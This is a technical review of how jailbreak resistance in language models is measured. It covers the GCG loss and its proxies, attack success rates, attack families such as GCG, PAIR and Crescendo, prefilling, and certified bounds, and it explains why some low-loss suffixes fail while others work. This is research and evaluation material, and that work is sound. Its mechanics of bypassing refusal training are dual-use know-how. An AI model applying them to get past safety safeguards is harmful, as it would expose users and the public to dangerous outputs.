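# Using adversarial attack objectives as standing measures of jailbreak resistance

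## What does an attack such as GCG minimise, and how is its success counted?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreak resistance is the model's ability to keep refusing despite such inputs. Researchers usually measure resistance by attacking the model and counting how often they succeed, which takes a lot of computing time. Many automated attacks, however, use a number to guide their search, and anyone with full access to the model can calculate that number without running the attack. The best-known example is the loss that Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) minimises. If that loss tracked resistance well enough, evaluators could record it for every new model as a robustness score.

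### Tokens, refusals and access

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One run of this calculation is called a forward pass. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In a chatbot, the text also contains the developer's standing instructions and markers that separate the user's message from the answer, neither of which the user controls.

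A model trained only to continue text has not been trained to refuse requests, so developers train it further, on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it recognises and declines harmful ones. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, calls the result a refusal mechanism. This training makes openings such as "I cannot" likely after a harmful request and openings such as "Sure, here is" unlikely. Compliant openings remain possible, however, and an attacker looks for an input that makes them likely again.

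How an attacker can search for a prompt depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can read its probabilities and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tree of Attacks* that black-box attacks also work, so keeping a model's details secret does not prevent jailbreaks. The GCG loss requires the model's probabilities for chosen tokens, which a developer always has for its own model but an outsider often does not.

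### The GCG loss

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG. The attack leaves the harmful request x as it stands and appends a suffix s, a run of tokens that it is free to change. It tries to make the model begin its answer with a target string t, the fixed opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The GCG loss is the negative log-probability of that string:

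L(x+s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x+s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token of the target, and the formula takes its probability as if the model had already written the target tokens before it. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to open with the target, and the loss rises without limit as the target becomes less likely. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still defines the loss as the same sum.

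GCG aims for an affirmative opening, although the attacker wants the dangerous content that follows. Zou and colleagues considered targeting the content itself and gave two reasons against it. A harmful request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker wrote down may not be the one the model is most likely to give. Targeting a specific answer would also tie the attack to a single request, when they wanted a suffix that worked on many. An affirmative opening avoids both problems, but it assumes that a model which has begun to comply will continue. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already noticed this tendency.

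The target has to be longer than one word, because a suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first token, without getting the attacker an answer. Restating the request in the target guards against this, but the loss still doesn't depend on anything the model writes after the target.

For example, if a model responds to a prompt by giving the three tokens of a target probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to a loss of 1.02. The probability of the whole target is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is also exp(−1.02). A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

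Not every attack adds up the tokens in this way. BEAST, an attack that Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, designed to be quick, minimises the target's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. In the example the average is 0.34 and the perplexity 1.41. For one model and one target this makes no difference to the ranking of prompts, because dividing by a constant leaves the order alone. Across targets of different lengths, the sum and the average can disagree:

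| Target | Token probabilities | Sum | Average per token | Probability of the whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Six tokens | 0.8 each | 1.34 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

By the sum, the six-token target is the less likely of the two. By the average it looks the more likely.

The choice between summing and averaging the loss over target tokens matters for a standing score, which evaluators compute the same way for every model and version so that they can compare them over time. Different models split the same string into different numbers of tokens. If one model splits the target into three tokens and another into four, and both give the whole string a probability of 0.36, the sums are equal but the averages are 0.34 and 0.26. The average would make the second model look weaker only because of its vocabulary. With sums, a target that restates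 a long request tends to have a larger loss, so a few wordy requests can dominate the mean over a benchmark. A reported loss is hard to interpret unless the report states whether it is a sum or an average.

### How GCG searches

A suffix consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot adjust it continuously by gradient descent, and testing every possible replacement at every position would take far too long. GCG instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at each suffix position to estimate roughly how much each replacement would lower the loss. It then draws a random batch from the promising replacements, calculates the true loss for each one, keeps the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the process. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) describes the standard procedure as running for a set number of steps and then returning only the suffix with the lowest loss of the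 whole run. The loss for that suffix is the attained loss, and the loss for the unmodified request is the starting loss. When GCG attacks a single request, no step in this loop checks whether the model's answer is harmful.

### Counting successes

That check comes afterwards and produces a different number, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. The judge can be a person, a simple rule or another language model. It marks each answer 1 if harmful and 0 if not, and the ASR is the average of these marks.

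Early judges relied on crude phrase matching. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about thirty phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This rule counts gibberish as a success and a helpful answer containing the word "illegal" as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues instead trained a language model to decide whether the answer was a real attempt at the harmful task. Faulty malicious code still counts, because otherwise a model could be rated safe merely for being incompetent. Newer judges also make mistakes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language-model judges do not measure robustness reliably.

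An ASR also depends on choices that have little to do with the model. The central point of *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is that an ASR estimates an underlying probability. Which probability it estimates depends on the set of requests, the attacker's resources, the definition of success and the rule for combining repeated tries. Two ASRs are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and both measurements are valid.

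In the original GCG experiments, Zou and colleagues counted success more leniently for Google's PaLM-2 than for the GPT and Claude models. They used settings that gave a single repeatable answer from GPT and Claude, but drew eight answers per prompt from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them complied. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of complying, eight answers would yield a success 57% of the time.

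Software details also affect the measured ASR. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for running such tests, corrected errors in how existing code handled tokens. On some models this raised the measured ASR by up to 28%, with the same weights, requests and attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under phrase-matching judges, changing the maximum answer length could shift the ASR by up to 30%. When a score that takes little compute predicts ASR poorly, the cause may therefore be how the ASR was measured rather than a flaw in the score.

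### The main kinds of attack

ASR also depends on which attack produced it. Researchers have built dozens, and it helps to group them into attack families, whose members search in the same way. These are the ones that come up most often:

- GCG swaps the tokens of a suffix, using gradients as a guide. The result usually looks like gibberish.
- BEAST builds a suffix token by token without gradients. It samples candidates from the model's own predictions, which keeps the text more readable, and retains those that make the target most likely.
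- AutoDAN, from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, starts with handwritten jailbreaks and breeds them with a genetic algorithm, using the GCG loss to decide which prompts survive.
- PAIR, from Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, has a second language model write a prompt, read the reply and the judge's verdict, and try again. TAP, the method of Mehrotra and colleagues, explores several rewrites at each step and discards the weak ones before sending them.
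- Human templates are prompts that people wrote by hand, often with a role for the model to play, into which an attacker can insert any request.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation. In Crescendo, which *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced, the attacker builds on the model's own replies to escalate and need not state the task outright.

GCG, BEAST and AutoDAN all use the probability of a target string to guide their search. PAIR and TAP use a judge's verdict instead, and people writing templates by hand had only the model's replies to go by. Multi-turn attacks are even less like GCG, because a model that a patient user has gradually led into harmful territory may never write anything like "Sure, here is". Developers have also tested less against these attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) noted that evaluations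 of defences relied mainly on single-message attacks.

### Comparing a cheap score with success rates

To test whether a score that takes little compute tracks ASR, researchers compute both for a set of models and report a correlation coefficient, which runs from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfect reversal). *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) reports three versions. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same calculation on ranks instead of values, so only the order counts. If there are no ties, Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order.

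Suppose a score that takes little compute rates four models 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their ASRs are 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%. The order matches perfectly, so Spearman and Kendall are both 1, but Pearson is only 0.80 because the points do not form a line. If the ASRs of the first two models were swapped, Pearson would barely change, to 0.79, while Spearman would fall to 0.8 and Kendall to 0.67. A developer choosing the safer of two models cares about the order. Someone who wants to estimate an ASR from the score also needs the relationship to follow a predictable curve. If the score is a loss, a low value should go with a high ASR, so a good score would have a correlation near −1.

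### Why a loss is an attractive score

Much of the starting loss's appeal is that it takes little compute. A full attack takes minutes of GPU time per request, and Mazeika and colleagues measured about twenty for GCG on a small model. The starting loss takes one forward pass, and the evaluator doesn't need to run a search or judge an answer. One pass is enough because the evaluator knows the target in advance, so the model can process the request and the target together and return the probability of every target token at once.

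A loss is also finer-grained than an ASR. If an attack fails on every request against two models, both have an ASR of 0%, yet one might have an attained loss of 3 and the other of 30. Zou and colleagues recorded the loss as a secondary measure in one test, where the aim was to make Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, output an exact harmful string. GCG reached an average loss of 0.1 and succeeded 88% of the time. An older method, AutoPrompt, reached 0.5 and succeeded 25% of the time, and two others stayed above 2 and never succeeded. Lower loss would be expected to accompany more success in that test, because success meant producing the target itself. In an ordinary jailbreak, the target is only the opening of the response, and the judge assesses the rest.

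The most ambitious argument for the loss is that it also applies to attacks that don't minimise it. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against suffix attacks, holds that gradient search, rewriting by another model and manual prompting all exploit the fact that some inputs make a harmful completion likely, and that the same formula captures this weakness. That is close to true by definition if the completion is a full harmful answer. But a standing score would have to rely on a short, fixed opening to an answer instead, and *Snare* uses the formula only as an analytical stand-in for designing its defence.

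## Which scores can be computed without a full attack, and what can each one prove?

Evaluators can compute several numbers, including the starting loss, much faster than they can run GCG in full. Some need only a single forward pass, while others run a small attack. The table lists these numbers roughly in order of increasing compute. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting its scores into probabilities, and a backward pass is the calculation that produces gradients.

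| Score | What the evaluator records | Access needed | Cost per request | Runs an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting loss | GCG loss on the unmodified request | Probabilities of chosen tokens | One forward pass | No |
| Logit gap | Best refusal logit minus best affirmative logit at the first answer token | Scores for nearly all next tokens | One forward pass | No |
| Gradient size or predicted drop | Estimated effect on the loss of changing the input | Weights | One forward and one backward pass | No, but GCG starts each step this way |
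| Direct prompting | Share of unmodified requests that get a harmful answer | Ability to send prompts | One answer and a judge, about 1 second | No |
| Prefilling | The same share when the answer already begins with the target | Control over the answer's first words | One answer and a judge, about 1 second | Yes, without a search |
| Embedding-space loss | Lowest loss over continuous token vectors | Weights | About 5 seconds | Yes |
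| Attained loss after a few steps | Lowest GCG loss in a short search | Weights | Hundreds of forward passes per step | Yes |

The timings come from Beyer and colleagues, who processed requests in batches. Their suite of six full attacks took 1,731 seconds (almost half an hour) per request on one H100 GPU.

### Starting loss

If the model samples its answer from its own probabilities, the chance that the answer begins with the target is exp(−L(x)), where L(x) is the starting loss. If that loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, the whole target has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens then does too, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write the target in full.

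A high loss doesn't prove that the model won't produce the target. Suppose a target has twenty tokens, and each is the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.4. The summed loss is 18.3, yet always picking the most likely token still produces the entire target. A high starting loss also doesn't rule out other compliant openings, such as "Of course" or the first step of the instructions.

### The refusal–affirmation logit gap

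One way to avoid depending on a single target string is to compare refusal with compliance at the first token of the answer. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, define the refusal–affirmation logit gap as

Δ₀ = max(logits of refusal tokens) − max(logits of affirmative tokens)

In the current version of the paper, accepted at NeurIPS 2026, Li and Liu present the method as a forward-pass diagnostic for alignment robustness. They use "alignment robustness" to mean only the margin by which a model prefers refusal at the first token, not the safety of the model as a whole.

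The token lists were compiled by hand from the first words of models' responses to harmful and harmless questions. The affirmative list has eight entries: "Certainly", "Sure", "Absolutely", "Yes", "Okay", "Here", "Surely" and "Definitely". The refusal list has about two dozen, including "cannot", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "illegal", "However" and "As an AI".

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A gap of 1.5 therefore means that the best refusal token is about 4.5 times as likely as the best affirmative one, and a gap of 12.7 means it is about 330,000 times as likely. The gap is also a lower bound on the starting loss if the target begins with a token on the affirmative list. That token is at most as likely as the best affirmative one, so its negative log-probability is at least Δ₀. A large gap thus guarantees a large starting loss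 on the same request, but later tokens in the target can also make the loss large.

To check that the gap reflects safety training, Li and Liu measured it in three small models before and after that training. They used all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and applied the same chat formatting for both versions of each model.

| Model | Median gap, base | Median gap, aligned | Mean shift |
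|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | +11.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.4 | +14.8 | +11.6 |

The aligned version had the wider gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of requests, depending on the model. This is good evidence that safety training affects the gap, but much weaker evidence that the gap can be used to rank two safety-trained models, because it is easier to tell a trained model from an untrained one.

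Li and Liu also tested whether attacks succeed more often when they close more of the gap. On each of three small models, they compared four additions to the request: the word "Sure", a GCG suffix, random text, and suffixes from their own search for text that closes the gap. Additions that left a smaller median gap had higher success rates. Li and Liu call this an internal consistency check because their search optimises the gap, but they add that the pattern also holds for random text and the "Sure" prefix, which were not optimised to close it. This is some independent support, but it rests on very few data points. The test also concerns the gap left after an attack on one model, whereas a standing score would have to use the starting gap to predict which of two models is easier to break.

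The paper's numbers allow a rough look at that second question. Li and Liu recalculated the mean gap on 100 AdvBench requests using different token lists. They also reported how often at least one of their eight suffixes jailbroke each model, counting only answers that complied and stayed on topic.

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap, original lists | 4.4 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
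| Mean gap, lists expanded with synonyms | 4.4 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| Mean gap, three tokens per list | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mean gap, lists adjusted for leading spaces | 0.9 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Success rate of eight suffixes | 95.2% | 91.4% | 62.7% |

With the original lists, a larger gap goes with a lower success rate, but not in proportion. Qwen's and Llama's gaps differ by 8.3 but their success rates by only 4 points, while Llama's and Gemma's gaps differ by 1.6 and their success rates by almost 29 points. With three tokens per list, Qwen moves from the smallest gap to the largest. Tokenisers store a word with a leading space and the same word without one as different tokens, and adjusting for this gives Llama the largest gap. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and Liu used "I'm sorry" as the refusal token and took the affirmative tokens from their attack suffixes. With those tokens, the Qwen models had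 the largest gaps and the Llama models the smallest.

Li and Liu conclude that evaluators should publish the exact token IDs and should not naively compare gap sizes across models with different tokenisers. This limits the gap's use as a standing score, but an evaluator could still use it to follow successive versions of one model if the tokeniser and lists stay fixed.

The gap does appear to reflect something real inside the model. Earlier research identified a direction in models' activations on which refusal depends. When Li and Liu removed this direction from Qwen2.5-7B, without adding a suffix, the success rate rose from 0% to 60%, compared with 52% for one of their suffixes. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, a suffix shifted the activations away from the refusal direction 2.5 times as far as random text did.

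A score based on one token misses any refusal or compliance that appears only later in the answer. On unmodified requests, the first token of the answer was on the refusal list in 92.1% to 98.8% of cases, and the rest were mostly longer openings such as "I'm sorry, but". The problem is larger for successful jailbreaks. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the first token as a stand-in for refusal. In about 10% of its cases, the answers to the refused request and the successful jailbreak began with the same word.

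Outsiders usually can't compute the gap either. Some hosted models return scores for only the twenty most likely next tokens. When Li and Liu used only the top twenty, the affirmative token they needed was among them on 8% of requests for Qwen, 2% for Gemma and none for Llama.

### Gradients

The gap and the starting loss both describe the model's response to one fixed input. A gradient adds information about nearby inputs. The simplest gradient score is its length. Another option is to use the gradient to predict how far the loss would fall if the attacker swapped one token. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) writes out the standard estimate, which comes from an older method called HotFlip:

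ΔL ≈ (E(w) − E(r)) · ∇L

Here E(r) is the current token's vector, E(w) is the replacement token's vector, and ∇L is the gradient of L at that position. An evaluator could add placeholder tokens as a suffix and record the largest predicted drop in L over all positions and replacements. One backward pass supplies the gradients for every position.

This estimate can be inaccurate because it extends a straight line from the current token, while the real loss curves. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make models misbehave, relies on such estimates being most accurate close to the starting point. According to the paper, GCG compensates for errors by testing large batches of candidates. GCG's success is therefore not evidence that the predicted drop is accurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it, which doesn't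 need to be exact because the attack still picks the final token by its true loss.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested the estimate directly, though not on a jailbreak loss. It used GCG to search for text that strongly activates particular features inside Gemma 2 2B. Among the shortlisted replacements that improved the result, nearly as many had poor gradient ranks as good ones, but the best-ranked replacements produced a disproportionate share of the total improvement. This suggests that the gradient helps a search find an occasional large gain but is a poor guide to the effect of any one replacement.

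Using gradients can make the search worse. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B behind a filter that blocks unnatural text. A search without gradients succeeded on 88.0% of requests within 100 steps, and adding gradient-based selection cut this to 42.7%. Chen, Wei and colleagues left gradients out partly because defences often include steps that gradients can't pass through.

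The length of the gradient is also ambiguous. It may be small because no nearby change would help an attacker, because the target is already almost certain, or because of gradient masking, where successful attacks exist but following the gradient steers the search away from them.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, used gradient size for a different purpose, detecting jailbreak prompts. Their "refusal loss" is the probability that the model does not refuse. They estimate it by sampling N answers and checking for refusal phrases. To estimate its gradient, they repeat this after each of P small random changes to the token vectors, for a total of N × (P + 1) answers, or 110 per request if N and P are both 10. On two models, harmful requests tended to have a lower refusal loss and a larger gradient than harmless ones, and the detector uses these differences. On Vicuna-7B, it reduced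 the average success rate of six attacks from 76.7% to 25.7%. Hu and colleagues did not try to rank models by robustness, which is a different task from telling harmful prompts from harmless ones on a single model.

### Direct prompting and prefilling

Direct prompting sends the model each harmful request unchanged and counts harmful answers instead of calculating a loss. Beyer and colleagues generated one answer per request, always taking the most likely token, and counted it as harmful only if two judges both flagged it. The method needs only an ordinary user's access. Its main limitation is that well-trained models rarely comply. If none of 300 requests succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and models with quite different rates below that level would look the same.

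Prefilling writes the target at the start of the answer and lets the model continue. This is a real attack wherever a provider allows it, and Beyer and colleagues noted that some hosted models, including Claude, did so when they wrote. It covers the part of the answer that the GCG loss leaves out. If h(x) is the probability that an answer beginning with the target turns out harmful, then

P(harmful answer to x) ≥ exp(−L(x)) × h(x)

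The right-hand side is a lower bound because it counts only answers that open with the target, and harmful answers can open in other ways. With a starting loss of 2 and h at 80%, at least about 11% of sampled answers are harmful. If h is close to zero because the model refuses after the opening, even a very low loss proves little about harm.

### Small attacks

An embedding-space attack doesn't require the suffix to consist of real tokens. It adjusts the suffix's vectors directly by gradient descent to lower the loss, which is much faster than testing tokens. A low loss shows that some set of vectors makes the target likely. It doesn't show that any text would, and a user who can only type text can't enter arbitrary vectors.

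Every real token corresponds to a vector, so a search over free vectors includes every text suffix of the same length as a special case. The lowest loss possible with free vectors is therefore no higher than the lowest possible with text. If an evaluator could prove that no vectors get below a loss of 5, no text of that length could either. Gradient descent doesn't provide that proof, because it only returns the lowest loss it found. The minimum over free vectors may also be so close to zero that it gives no useful lower bound for text.

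The remaining option is to run GCG itself and stop early. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 512 candidate replacements per step, so ten steps at that setting would take about 5,000 forward passes. This is still much less than a full attack, and the result applies to real text. It also depends heavily on the search settings:

- Increasing the limit from 100 to 500 steps raised the success rate of Chen and colleagues' attack from 88.0% to 99.3%.
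- Starting every request from the same suffix, instead of reusing the suffix found for the previous request, lowered the 100-step rate to 36.0%.
- With gradient-based selection, three runs that differed only in their random seed succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of requests.

Cardoso and colleagues saw similar variation in their feature search. Repeated runs from the same starting text typically ended with activations that spanned a fifth of the highest activation in their reference data. A short search can therefore give the same model different scores, so a standing score based on such a search would need a fixed number of steps, a fixed starting text and several seeds.

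### A high loss does not show strength

Let L*(x) be the minimum loss, the lowest that any permitted suffix could produce for request x. A search that finds suffix s shows only that

L*(x) ≤ L(x+s)

Every attained loss is therefore an upper bound on the minimum loss. The starting loss is also an upper bound if the attacker may leave the suffix empty. A low attained loss proves that at least one suffix makes the target likely, but a high one could mean either that no better suffix exists or that the search missed it. Chen and colleagues make the same point about success rates. When an attack fails, successful inputs may still exist, so measured robustness is an upper bound on worst-case robustness.

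Li and Liu, for example, fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse requests carrying four of their suffixes, then ran a new search on each model. The search broke the 0.5B model on 56.2% of requests and the 7B model on none. The first result proves that the smaller model remained vulnerable. The second shows that the larger model resisted this search at this budget, but Li and Liu say it doesn't guarantee resistance to stronger attackers.

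Ranking models by starting loss requires a further assumption, namely that searching lowers the loss by similar amounts on all of them. Consider two models:

| | Starting loss | Largest possible drop | Minimum loss | Probability of the target at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 | 11 | 1 | 37% |
| Model B | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.7% |

A looks safer on the unmodified request, because its probability of opening with the target is about 1 in 163,000, compared with 1 in 3,000 for B. With the best suffix, however, A is about 55 times as likely as B to produce the target. The order reverses because A's loss drops by 8 more than B's but started only 4 higher. In general, the model that starts with the higher loss also ends with the higher loss only if its extra drop is smaller than the initial gap.

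A short search may not reveal the reversal. If the first few steps lower A by 2 and B by 3, the attained losses are 10 and 5, and the evaluator still ranks A as safer. That ranking is wrong even though both losses are correct upper bounds.

It isn't safe to assume that each token change lowers the gap by the same amount in every model. In Li and Liu's measurements, larger models within a family tended to start with larger gaps, but they also had more individual tokens with an unusually strong effect on the gap, which often compensated for the larger start and kept the search efficient. A starting score can therefore be misleading, because a model that starts further from compliance may also move further with each change.

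### What a certified lower bound would need

To prove strength, an evaluator would need a number c such that L(x+s) ≥ c for every permitted suffix s. Checking every suffix is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of twenty tokens.

For image classifiers, researchers often use randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over many noisy copies of the input, usually made by adding a small random number to each pixel. If the average clearly favours one class, small changes to the image provably can't reverse the result. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this method does not transfer directly to language models, because continuous noise isn't well defined over discrete tokens. Smoothing for text has to hide or replace whole tokens instead.

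Chen and colleagues work out what hiding tokens can guarantee. Suppose the defence hides each token with probability β, and let g(x) be the average probability of the desired behaviour over many random hidings. An attacker changes d tokens. With probability βᵈ the defence hides all of them, and the model then sees the same text as it would without the attack. In the remaining cases the calculation assumes the worst, which gives

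g(attacked x) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ)

To apply this to the first word of a target, suppose that the defence hides 90% of tokens and that the model opens with a word other than "Sure" 95% of the time. If the attacker changes five tokens, the bound is 0.95 − 0.41 = 0.54, so "Sure" has a probability of at most 0.46 and the certified loss for that word is at least 0.78. With twenty changed tokens, the certified loss falls to 0.07, which is almost worthless. Hiding fewer tokens weakens the bound further, while hiding more leaves too little of the request for the model to assess. Even a good certificate would apply only to the smoothed system, because the original model processes every token.

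Chen and colleagues consider certifying that a model never opens with "sure". Their criterion is that the probability of "sure" must be less than 1 divided by the vocabulary size, since a token that unlikely can never be the model's first choice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound above could meet this criterion for a single changed token only if the defence hid at least 99.999% of the text. The certificate would not cover attacks that aim for a different opening. Chen and colleagues also discuss certifying the model's full answers, but expect this to remain difficult in practice.

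They therefore certify safety detectors, which only have to classify a request as harmful or not. A smoothed detector based on GPT-4o withstood an average of 2.02 token changes anywhere in an AdvBench request without changing its classification. A detector based on Llama-3-8B withstood an average of 6.41 changes when the attacker could alter only the suffix. The suffixes in Chen and colleagues' tests were twenty tokens long.

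Longer-range guarantees rely on assumptions about the attacks. SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the resulting answers. Its original proof assumed that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. For GCG and PAIR, the success rate declined gradually as more characters changed. The paper uses a weaker assumption, that a changed jailbreak fails with at least a certain probability, and estimates that probability from attack data. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on future jailbreaks being as fragile as those in the data, so it doesn't bound the loss over untried suffixes.

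## Within one model, does a lower loss mean a prompt is more likely to work?

Within one model, prompts with a lower GCG loss succeed more often, but some with very low losses fail and many with higher losses work. A single model is also the most favourable setting for using the loss to predict success, because every prompt is tested against the same vocabulary and response tendencies.

### Working suffixes that the search discards

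In 2024, Liao and Sun tested whether a lower loss meant a prompt was more likely to work on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. In their GCG runs, they tried 256 candidate suffixes at each of 1,000 steps and kept all the candidates instead of only the one with the lowest loss. They then had the model answer the request with each candidate attached, always taking the most likely next token. An answer generally counted as harmful only if both a phrase list and a trained classifier flagged it.

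For one randomly chosen request, Liao and Sun plotted the loss of every candidate and marked which ones worked. Candidates with lower losses were more likely to work, but some of them failed, and each step also produced many successful candidates with higher losses. Because the plot covers only one request, it shows that such exceptions exist but not how common they are.

A second experiment covered 30 requests. The lowest-loss suffix jailbroke the model on 6 of them (20%), while at least one of the candidates GCG tried worked on 23 (77%). On 17 requests, therefore, GCG had found a working suffix and discarded it for one with a lower loss. On Vicuna-7B, which has weaker safety training, the lowest-loss suffix worked on 93% of requests, and at least one candidate worked on all of them.

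The jump from 20% to 77% compares one try with about a quarter of a million, so it doesn't show that the loss is useless. A fairer comparison is between the lowest-loss suffix and one picked at random. For the Llama-2 requests where at least one suffix worked, Liao and Sun counted an average of about 12,300 working suffixes out of at most 256,000, or roughly one in twenty. Over all 30 requests, a random suffix would therefore have worked about 4% of the time, against 20% for the lowest-loss one. By this rough estimate, choosing by loss made success about five times as likely, though the chosen suffix still failed on four out of five requests.

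Judge errors may also inflate the 77%. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 39.5% in fifty harmless answers, and one is almost certain in 256,000. Errors at that rate would produce only about 2,600 false successes in 256,000 answers, too few to explain the average of 12,300. A few individual requests could still be counted as successes only because of judge errors.

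### A refusal in the first token

Liao and Sun traced many of the low-loss failures to the first word of the answer. The GCG loss adds up the terms for all the target tokens, so nine easy tokens can hide a difficult one. Take two prompts and a target of ten tokens:

| | Probability of first token | Probability of each later token | Loss | Probability of the whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.05 | 0.99 | 3.09 | 4.6% |
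| Prompt B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.57 | 2.8% |

Prompt A has the lower loss, so GCG would keep it. But suppose that after prompt A, the word "Sorry" has a probability of 0.9. A model that always picks the most likely token then opens with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse, whereas after prompt B it writes the whole target. The high probabilities in the rest of row A don't affect its response, because the formula calculates them as if the model had already written "Sure".

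Prompt A has the lower loss, and if the model samples its answers, it produces the exact target more often than prompt B. Prompt B may still be the better jailbreak. It produces the target's first token 70% of the time, compared with 5% for prompt A, and an answer that departs from the target at the fourth word may still comply.

To check this explanation, Liao and Sun took failed suffixes with low losses and looked at where each target token ranked among the model's predictions. The later tokens ranked at or near the top, while the first token ranked far lower. Giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss did not fix the problem well, so they went back to keeping every candidate.

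Prefilling experiments also suggest that the opening words are especially important. *Blink of an eye* (2025) started Llama-3.1-8B's answers with more and more of the phrase "Sure, here is how to" and measured how often the completed answer was harmful. The rate jumped after only a few tokens. An evaluator could therefore record the first token's loss separately, much as the refusal–affirmation gap does. This would expose prompt A, but it would not help with prompts that make the model produce the whole target without a harmful answer.

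### A compliant opening with a harmless answer

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) gives an example of a low loss with a harmless answer. Ordinary GCG found a suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B a probability of over 60% of opening with the target, which means a loss below 0.51. The model wrote the opening but then completed the answer harmlessly, in an almost mocking tone.

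In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They ran GCG against four models on 50 requests and labelled 800 answers by hand. Besides direct refusals, they found incomplete answers, which stop soon after the opening, and unfaithful ones, which are off-topic, vague or unrealistic. For example, one answer to a request about planting a bomb gave advice on planting seeds. Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer direct refusals but more incomplete and unfaithful answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%.

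Zhu and colleagues also varied the length of the suffix. A longer suffix gives the search more room and generally led to a lower final loss, so this shows what happens when the loss falls on the same model:

| Model | Success, 20-token suffix | Success, 40-token suffix | Direct refusals, 20 tokens | Direct refusals, 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0% | 26.1% | 72.3% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8% | 16.4% | 45.6% | 37.3% |
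| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 16.5% | 48.3% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 5.3% |

Success doubled on Llama-2, the oldest of the four models, but barely changed on the three newer ones. Gemma-2 almost never refused outright, so a search that made its opening even more compliant could help only a little. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the newer models to recover after a compliant opening.

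Prefilling is the cleanest test because it removes the search. When Zhu and colleagues wrote the usual target into the answer, the loss no longer mattered and direct refusals disappeared. But so many answers were still incomplete or unfaithful that the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. On these models, even a perfect loss would not have guaranteed a successful jailbreak.

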